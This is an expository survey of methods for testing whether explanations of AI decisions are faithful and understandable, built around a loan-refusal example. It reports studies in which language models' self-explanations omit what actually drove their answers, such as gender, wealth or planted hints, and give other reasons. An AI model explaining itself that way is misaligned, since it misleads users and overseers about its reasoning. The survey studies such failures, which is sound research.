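Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. A test of it treats the text as a hypothesis about the model. The reader works out what the text implies for a changed case, and the tester runs the model on that case to see whether the reader was right. Two letters to the refused applicant imply different things:

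| Letter | What a reader would predict | Risk according to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank refused you because of your high debts." | With average debts, you would get the loan | 30% | Confirmed |
| "The bank refused you because of your low income." | With an average income, you would get the loan | 50%, still a refusal | Refuted |

Human readers can take part in this test without their approval affecting the score. They predict the model's output rather than rate the text, and the model's actual output determines whether they are right. A reader who finds the income letter completely convincing will predict wrongly and lower the letter's score.

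The result depends on the test cases, though. If the bank refused only people with a risk above 60%, either average debts or an average income would be enough to get the loan. Both letters would pass, and a tester would need other cases or the predicted risks to tell them apart. The wording matters too. "Low income contributed to the refusal" is true, because an average income would lower the risk by 20 points.

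The score also depends on the reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is false or that people can't understand it. If readers couldn't have guessed the answers without the explanation, a high score requires it to be both reasonably accurate and understandable.

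### Do explanations help people predict?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to rule out such guessing. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

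In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

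Comparing the two rounds separates the effect of the explanations from what the students could work out without them. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students who knew a lot about incomes or films couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

The experiment covered LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A "decision boundary" method shows a series of edits that reverse the prediction. The prototype method uses its own neural network, which classifies a case by its similarity to a stored example and shows that example to the reader. The fifth, a composite, combines the other four. Before seeing any explanations, the students were right about 71% of the time on the income data and 63% on the film reviews.

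| Explanation | Change in accuracy, income data (points) | Change in accuracy, film reviews (points) | Average rating, income data (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | 5.0 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | 4.2 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | 5.1 |

In this table, only LIME's change on the income data is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test, the prototype method improved accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, and no method clearly helped in the forward test. These estimates are very uncertain. The interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and with twenty comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Smaller benefits may also have gone undetected.

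The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". On the income data, the composite got the second-highest rating but improved students' predictions the least. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher made better predictions from it. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A weak relationship is possible, but ratings would be a poor substitute for testing students' predictions.

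One of the film reviews shows why good-looking explanations can fail. The model judged "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and the students had to predict its output after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted that the output would be negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" leads to a positive prediction, which doesn't help once the word is gone. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, so it missed whatever the prediction depended on.

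A loan letter can fail in the same way as Anchor. "The bank refuses applicants with debts as high as yours" may be true, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the bank would accept them with lower debts.

### Precision and generality

The explanations in that experiment were mostly weights, rules and examples. Chen and colleagues developed a version of the counterfactual test for ordinary prose. They used it on GPT models' explanations of their own answers, but it would work for any text about any model.

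In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation sounds reasonable and may well be true of Casablanca, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers similar questions.

To test a text in this way, a language model first writes related questions, ten for each explanation in the main experiment. People then decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps, but have to follow the explanation wherever it applies. Questions for which it implies no answer drop out, which removed about 40% of them. For the remaining set *C\**, precision is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer that people inferred:

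$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\,[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

Here *h(x′)* is the answer that people inferred and *o* is the model's actual answer. Generality measures how varied the questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'')$$

where α is the similarity between two questions, for instance the share of words they have in common.

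In the loan case, three other applicants are possible if each feature is either average or as bad as the real applicant's. Suppose one letter claims that the bank refuses people with high debts and accepts everyone else, while another claims that it refuses people with low incomes and accepts everyone else.

| Applicant | Debt letter | Income letter | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, average debt | Accept | Accept | Accept (20%) |
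| Low income, average debt | Accept | Refuse | Accept (30%) |
| Average income, high debt | Refuse | Accept | Refuse (50%) |

The debt letter has a precision of 3/3 = 1 and the income letter 1/3. Both have the same generality because they make predictions about the same three applicants. If similarity is the share of features with the same value, the three pairs have similarities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The average is 1/3, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A more cautious letter might tell the applicant only that they would have got the loan with average debts. Its precision is also 1, but it covers a single case, so there are no pairs for calculating generality. A bank that optimised only for precision would write very cautious letters.

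On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. As a check on the measure, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They ran the test only with explanations, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds a round without them, as Hase and Bansal had done.

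People also rated how plausible each explanation was, but these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at almost 0.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that training language models to write explanations people like may not make them more precise. Precision was also unrelated to generality, so an explanation that covers many cases is no more likely to be right about them.

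### Testing each claim before the reader sees it

A bank could use the same idea to correct a letter before sending it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that does this, FAX, in which a language model answers questions about another model's decisions. It can use explainers such as SHAP, as in earlier question-answering systems like TalkToModel, but its first answer is only a draft. FAX then does the following:

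1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the model.
2. It looks up the evidence for each claim and picks out those that rest only on SHAP, another unreliable source or general knowledge.
3. For each of these claims, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong. It can edit the input and run the model, or search for a change that reverses the decision.
4. It runs the tests and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
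5. It writes the final answer, removing or rewriting refuted claims. Inconclusive claims have to go too, unless the text makes the uncertainty clear.

SHAP can suggest claims but can't confirm them. Only the model's output on an edited input counts as a test. For the refused applicant, an invented draft might go through the process like this:

| Claim in the draft | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
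| The bank refused you because of your low income | Set income to average: 50%, still a refusal | Refuted, so FAX removes it |
| The bank refused you because of your high debts | Set debt to average: 30%, loan granted | Corroborated, so it stays |
| Large repayments leave little money for unexpected bills | None, because no edit to the applicant's data can test it | Not a claim about the model |

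Kim, Mun and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three models to play it. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. All three might collect wood in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain a move. The benchmark has 41 situations, each with a question, such as why the model makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

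A language model derives five predictions from each answer. Each prediction states a change to the game and the move that, according to the answer, the game-playing model would then make. A program makes the change, runs the game-playing model and checks whether its move matches the prediction. The answer's faithfulness is the share of predictions that are correct, which is close to the measure Chen and colleagues call precision.

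| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer outputs without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the testing step | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Every language model's answers were fluent, including those that gave almost no idea of what the game-playing model would do. Letting the language model reconsider its draft without running any tests didn't help. Kim, Mun and colleagues compared three versions of the same 123 drafts, one revised after testing the claims (FAX), one revised after general reflection and one left alone. They scored all three together, and FAX got 0.40, while the other two both got 0.18. This comparison is fairer than 0.46 against 0.18, which come from separate scoring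 runs, but the gap is still large.

More than half of the predictions based on FAX's answers were still wrong. The score may also overstate FAX's performance somewhat, because FAX tests its claims with the same kind of edits the benchmark uses. If an answer reports what happened after a certain edit, the scoring model could repeat that edit. Kim, Mun and colleagues acknowledge that some answers lead to easier tests than others. FAX scored only 0.28 with a smaller scoring model, though it still came first.

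The tests also use many tokens. FAX uses about 38,700 per question, 2.6 times as many as the same system without testing, so explaining 100,000 loan decisions would take almost four billion. A bank could do much of this with fewer tokens by having a program replace each feature with its average and put the results into the prompt, although this would miss effects that appear only when several features change together.

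The evaluation included no human readers. The same language model that wrote the explanations also graded their fluency and informativeness and derived the predictions. The results therefore don't show whether people would predict the model's moves better after reading FAX's answers.

Even a confirmed claim is evidence only about the edit that FAX tried. Some edits produce impossible cases, such as an applicant with no debts who still makes monthly repayments, and we learn little from the model's output for such a person. Edited applicants are also artificial, so a lender that set out to get misleading results from explainers might be able to get them from these tests too.

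### When general knowledge is enough to pass

Kim, Mun and colleagues also tested FAX on three familiar datasets, about diabetes, rearrest and German credit. They counted a prediction as correct if an edit moved the classifier's output in the direction the explanation implied, so random explanations would score about 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.70 for FAX.

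The language model couldn't examine the classifiers, so it must have relied on general knowledge. For example, a reader can easily guess that more previous crimes will raise the predicted risk of rearrest. To test how well such guessing works, Kim, Mun and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and trained a new classifier on the rest.

| Dataset | Feature removed | Language model without tools: before / after | FAX: before / after |
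|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Glucose level | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | Number of previous crimes | 0.78 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| German credit | Loan amount | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

After the change, the language model's average score fell to 0.63. (The paper gives 0.68 in its text and 0.60 in its tables, but the three scores in its appendix average 0.63.) On the rearrest data it did worse than chance, presumably because it still treated previous crimes as important to a classifier that no longer had that information. The drop supports the view that the language model had been guessing, though most of the drop comes from the rearrest data. On the diabetes data its score rose, perhaps because the new classifier relied on other well-known risk factors.

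FAX's average hardly changed, at 0.71, so its explanations seem to depend less on such guesses. But without the testing step, the same system scored 0.71 before the features were removed and 0.67 afterwards, so the large benefit from the game almost disappears on the kind of data a bank would use.

A high simulatability score on familiar data can thus come from a text that contains nothing specific about the model. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by measuring readers' accuracy before they saw the explanations and by including many cases that the model got wrong. A bank could also pick applicants whom its model treats unexpectedly, for example by counting delayed payments in their favour, and check whether the letters lead readers to the right prediction. A writer that relies on common sense would fail on those cases.

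## Can a language model explain a decision without a separate explainer?

The language model without tools in Kim, Mun and colleagues' experiment had to guess how the classifiers worked because it was not given their predictions for other cases. A bank could instead give a language model its risk model's predictions for a number of applicants and ask which features matter. The language model would then identify the important features as well as write the explanation.

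A bank could also ask a language model, instead of a risk model, whether to grant the loan. If the applicant then asks for the reasons, the same language model can generate a self-explanation, an account of its own answer. This account may draw on information about how the model reached its answer that an outsider would have to infer from examples, or it may just be plausible text.

### Explaining another model from examples

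In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of LIME to rank the features that mattered most for a model's prediction. They trained logistic regression models, which give each feature a fixed weight, and neural networks on tables about credit, income, rearrest and blood donation. The prompts called the features A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 couldn't rely on knowing what usually matters to a lender.

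| Prompt | What GPT-4 receives | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 16 slightly altered copies of the case, with the model's output for each | Think about the question, then rank the features |
| Altered copies with a guide | The same | Rate each feature from 0 to 100 and add it to a running ranking |
| Sample explanations | A few other cases, with rankings from an explainer such as LIME | Continue the pattern for the new case |

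In the loan case, the applicant's risk would fall from 70% to 30% in the altered copy with average debt, but only to 50% in the one with average income. A language model could easily identify debt as the more important factor from these results.

For logistic regression, Kroeger and colleagues could compare the rankings with the model's own weights. LIME was almost perfect with 1,000 altered copies but only about as good as GPT-4 with 16. In an early version of the work, *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (2023), language models identified the most important feature 72% of the time and did worse on longer lists.

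GPT-4 also beat SHAP on this test, but the comparison is unfair to SHAP. A weight measures how strongly the prediction responds to a feature, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from average on that feature. If an applicant's debt is average, its SHAP value can correctly be near zero even if debt has the largest weight.

Given four sample explanations in the third prompt, GPT-4 matched the explainer that had produced them. For logistic regression, it could have copied the ranking from the samples, because the model's weights have the same order for every case. But it also did well on neural networks, where the order can vary. This prompt still needs a separate explainer to produce the samples.

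Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested language models without giving them altered copies of the input. They trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees on 39,239 loans with 24 features. Three language models received one applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the applicant had repaid, and had to name the four most important features. Picking four features at random would get 17% right on average.

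| Model to explain | Correct features, no samples | Correct features, two sample explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6–20% | 18–52% |
| Boosted trees | 10–23% | 20–38% |

Without samples, two of the three language models did worse than chance on the logistic regression, presumably because they named features that usually matter to lenders. A more capable language model wouldn't solve this problem, since a single prediction contains very little information about which features produced it.

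When the prompt included the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one mistake in 3,000 attempts, which was to change "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a feature's name. This was easier than writing a narrative because they only had to return a list.

A bank that can run its model on altered copies of an applicant's data can easily run SHAP or LIME on thousands of them, so it has no good reason to use a language model for this. The method might be more useful to someone who can get only a few predictions, such as a consumer group testing a lender's website.

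### Planted hints and inserted words

When a language model makes a decision, the easiest explanation to get is a self-explanation, written by the same model. The model can write its reasons after the answer, or it can write out its reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show in *Walk the Talk?* how a language model's explanation of its own decision can be misleading. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

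Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer by adding information to the prompt. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews several such tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the suggested answer is A. If the model switches to A and its chain of thought doesn't mention the remark, the explanation has left out something that influenced the answer. A bank could similarly add a note that a colleague would refuse the loan and, if the model then refuses it, check whether the explanation mentions the note.

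A failure is good evidence if the answer changes reliably, because the hint is the only difference between the two prompts. A pass is much weaker evidence, since an explanation that mentions a colleague's note might still omit the influence of the applicant's postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not detect that the hint influenced its answer, in which case we shouldn't expect the explanation to mention it. Even if so, the explanation would mislead the applicant just as much.

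Atanasova and colleagues (2023) used ordinary words instead of hints. A helper model inserts words that change the answer, and the explanation fails if it doesn't mention them. Suppose adding "large" before "overdraft" turns an approval into a refusal. The explanation "you owe the bank a lot of money" is reasonable, but it could fail because the automatic check looks for the inserted word, not its meaning. The word might also shift the model's attention to another part of the application, which then causes the refusal.

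In a second test, Atanasova and colleagues built a new input from the reasons in each explanation and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Up to 14% of explanations failed on one dataset and up to 40% on another. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the difference to the test's setup, which needs separate handwritten rules for each dataset.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning. But a model that can answer the question without any reasoning could also give the same answer despite the mistake, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

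### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is high if the two sets of contributions are similar. It would be low if "debts" contributed most to a refusal but "income" contributed most to the explanation. The measure doesn't require specially written edits.

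They ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on 11 open language models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data, so a bank that relied on only one could easily get the wrong impression. CC-SHAP agreed most with the inserted-word test. Models trained for conversation were more consistent than versions without this training, but consistency had no clear relationship with model size.

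Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests don't check whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations in different ways that happen to agree.

CC-SHAP may be too strict even as a necessary condition. An explanation that adds "your income was high enough" has to draw on the words about income, even if they hardly affected the refusal. The broader argument matters most to someone who worries that a model behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. A loan applicant mainly cares about the model's behaviour, and consistency tests still provide evidence of how it responds to the changes they cover.

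### Measuring the effect of each concept

Matton and colleagues compare what the explanations cite with what actually changes the answer. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept *C* is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change:

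$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *P(Y | x)* is the probability of each answer to the original question *x*, and ℂ′ is the set of alternative values for the concept. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 if they are the same. Matton and colleagues then calculate how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these rates, which is at most 1.

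Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant in 80% of repeated runs, and the bank tests three changes:

| Change to the application | Refusals after the change | Effect | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average debt | 10% | 1.15 | 95% |
| Different postcode | 50% | 0.22 | 0% |
| Average income | 75% | 0.01 | 80% |

The correlation is about 0.5, because the explanations are right about debt but leave out the postcode and exaggerate income. The bank would learn more from the table than from this score, because the table shows the postcode's hidden influence, which may be a sign of discrimination.

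Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exams | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, we can't be confident that GPT-3.5's explanations were really the most faithful. GPT-4o's score of 0.56, for example, has an interval from 0.24 to 0.86.

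One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it couldn't tell. Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the information about wealth was removed, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. So mentioning wealth made it less willing to choose, probably because of safety training, although the reason it gave was that the question was ambiguous.

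GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. A model can therefore score fairly high while its explanations omit an important factor.

When Claude answered a medical question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed, the patient's mental status affected its answer most, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. Claude always cited her vital signs, which affected the answer much less. A doctor who used those explanations to check Claude's reasons would have looked at the wrong evidence.

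The method changes one concept at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when two concepts change together. It doesn't always handle related concepts well, and the language model that rewrites the questions sometimes makes mistakes.

### The positive case

An explanation can omit something and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) therefore measured how much self-explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers, as Hase and Bansal did in their experiment with students. They also argue that planted hints rarely fool newer models, so tests that rely on these hints have fewer and fewer cases to measure.

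The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets and explained its answers. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each observer saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. For most of the datasets, the similar question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic cases that editing a record can produce.

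The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

On 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which corresponded to scores between 11% and 37%. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. The benefit also depended on the subject, with average scores of 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

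To test whether the models' self-explanations draw on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models do have some self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of the case that any good model could have written.

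Worryingly, about 6–15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

In the income data, though, education and occupation were more likely than average to be behind the misleading explanations, while sex and race were not. Models may therefore sometimes be poor at describing how they use relevant information, rather than hiding a bias.

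Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But for Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, and the actual score was 36%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

These are averages for short profiles and yes-or-no answers, and the observers were language models rather than people.

### Are these tests suitable for language models?

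*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that tests based on changing the input are poorly suited to self-explanations, for several reasons. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can affect the answer, so a different answer doesn't prove that the changed fact mattered. Asking for an explanation can also alter the decision. Conversely, the answer may stay the same because the model relies on general knowledge. For example, a model may still judge a film review to be positive after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. Finally, strange edits can lead to refusals or give the model clues it wouldn't have in real use.

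Some of these problems have practical solutions. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question, which reduces the effect of randomness, and Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid strange edits. A bank could also make harmless changes, such as moving a comma, and check that changing the debts has a much larger effect. If a model's explanation gives the opinion words as the reason for its answer, but the answer stays the same without them, the test has arguably worked. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. Their argument is strongest against tests that remove words and run the model only once.

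Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to also ask whether explanations help people make decisions and act on them. A doctor could treat a language model's text as an argument for or against a diagnosis and check it against the patient's records. The text might be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. This works for readers who can judge the argument and make the decision themselves. But a loan applicant who spends a year paying off debts because of an explanation needs it to be true of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so usefulness can't replace faithfulness.

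### Training models to describe their own computations

The models in these tests were not specially trained to explain themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried such training in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using hints much like those in Turpin and colleagues' test. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result in words, including the new answer.

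| Model making the prediction | Completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with training | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B with training | 83% |

Removing the hint changed the answer about half the time, but before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 9% of cases. After training, it predicted changes much better than Llama, which had learned from the same kind of examples. This fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have some self-knowledge, though the advantage here is much larger than in their study.

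Anyone can check these descriptions by removing the hint and running the model again. A bank could use the same method for loan applications by changing the debts or the postcode, recording the new decisions, and training the language model to predict them. But this still requires a separate explainer, because the language model is trained on the explainer's results. For a single applicant, it would also be simpler to change the application and rerun the model than to ask a trained copy what would happen.

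Li and colleagues also trained models to describe activations, the numbers a language model computes between reading its input and producing its output. For instance, a pattern of activations might appear whenever a text mentions a city. To check a description, another language model uses it to predict where in a text the pattern will appear, and a program compares these predictions with the real activations.

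*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a more general approach and trains a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. In one informal test, a model wrote 14 details about the film *Her*, three of which were wrong. The oracle flagged three details, two of which were wrong. Asking the original model follow-up questions worked about as well.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that activation oracles are often vague and invent things, and that better training data reduces both problems. Their answers also come without any measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to add one, using models that had learned a secret word. When the user could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one.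 A bank could have an oracle score a list of possible reasons for a refusal in the same way, although nobody would know the correct answer, as the researchers did in the secret-word tests.

### Turning descriptions back into activations

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a check that doesn't need a known answer. One copy of a language model turns activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The training minimises

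$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - AR(z)\bigr\|^2$$

where *h* is the original set of activations, *z* is the description and *AR(z)* is the reconstruction. The resulting descriptions let the second copy reconstruct 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions can help specialists. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

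In another test, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

However, many claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about a text's general theme were accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The writing also gets worse during training, because training rewards only good reconstruction.

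The same post shows a more serious problem, which is that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. It compares two versions of the system for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one trained starting from normal descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. The second could reconstruct 68% of the variation, almost as much as the first (70%), although 99.3% of its claims didn't fit the text. In the normal version, the share of claims that did fit fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. One possible reason is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. Larger models may do better.

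Li and colleagues hope that trained models will explain themselves to people without technical knowledge in ordinary conversation rather than through special software. A sentence like "without the hint, I would have answered B" would be easy for anyone to understand. But the researchers tested only whether the descriptions were correct, not whether lay readers could use them, and they warn that high-stakes uses still require more rigorous checks.

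Descriptions of activations are much harder to use, though written in plain English. Each one covers a single point in the text rather than the reason for a decision. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting individual claims, and try to confirm their findings with other methods. A loan applicant couldn't do this, so a bank shouldn't put such descriptions in its letters.

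## What do lay readers understand from a textual explanation?

A letter explaining a loan refusal can describe the bank's model accurately and still leave the applicant with a false belief. An applicant who reads that high debts were the main reason might conclude that the bank turns down everyone with high debts, or that income played no part. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure intelligibility. They mostly use four methods, which can produce different results for the same text.

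| Measure | In the loan case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Count the words and syllables in the letter | Whether applicants know the terms and what they conclude |
| Rating | Ask applicants how well they understand the letter | Whether they are right |
| Comprehension question | Ask which factor raised the risk most | False conclusions that no question covers |
| Prediction | Ask whether the bank would accept them with average debts | Whether a wrong answer is the fault of the reader or the letter |

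### Measuring intelligibility

Formulas are the cheapest option. A popular one is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs. *Classroom AI* (2026), a study of language models as teachers for particular grades, gives it as:

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, so it doesn't measure whether a reader understands an explanation. "The bank refused you because of your high debts" scores about grade 2.3. Changing "high" to "low" makes the sentence absurd but leaves its grade the same. "Your debt has a high SHAP score" scores −1.1, below first grade, because every word has one syllable, yet few applicants would understand it.

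Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch–Kincaid grade correlated with the ratings at only 0.16, and the best formula, which measures word familiarity, reached 0.37. Most formulas placed one summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome at college level or higher, yet readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for ease. The summary explains that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease, but the formulas don't account for such explanations.

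Language models judged readability better than the formulas did, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that measures based on language models did better, with correlations of up to 0.73. But even a perfect measure of this kind would predict only how easy people find a text.

Asking readers directly has the same limit, and the wording of the question can make it worse. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) compares stories with SHAP plots on five-point scales, one of which rates how well the explanation fits common sense. A faithful explanation of an odd model would score lower on that scale.

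Researchers can ask readers whether they understand an explanation and also test whether they do. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025), people from fertility support groups say whether they understand a prediction tool's graph, then answer questions that they can only get right by reading it correctly.

The strictest test is to have readers predict the model's output, which measures simulatability. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) collects 20 such predictions per person and hides the model's decision, because participants could otherwise copy it. It treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. A loan applicant might predict every refusal correctly and still not know how to contest one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds that a reader's prediction can agree with the model or with the explanation. If a refusal letter wrongly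 blames low income, an applicant who expects to get the loan with an average income has understood the letter but may be wrong about the model.

### Convincing stories

Martens and colleagues, whose XAIstories method has GPT-4 write narratives from an explainer's output, used several of these measures in four surveys.

In one survey, 66 people without a data science background each read two narratives based on SHAP values. They knew whether the model's prediction was right. Asked to answer yes or no, they said the narrative was a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes this as a preference for narratives over the bare explainer output, but participants weren't asked to compare the two.

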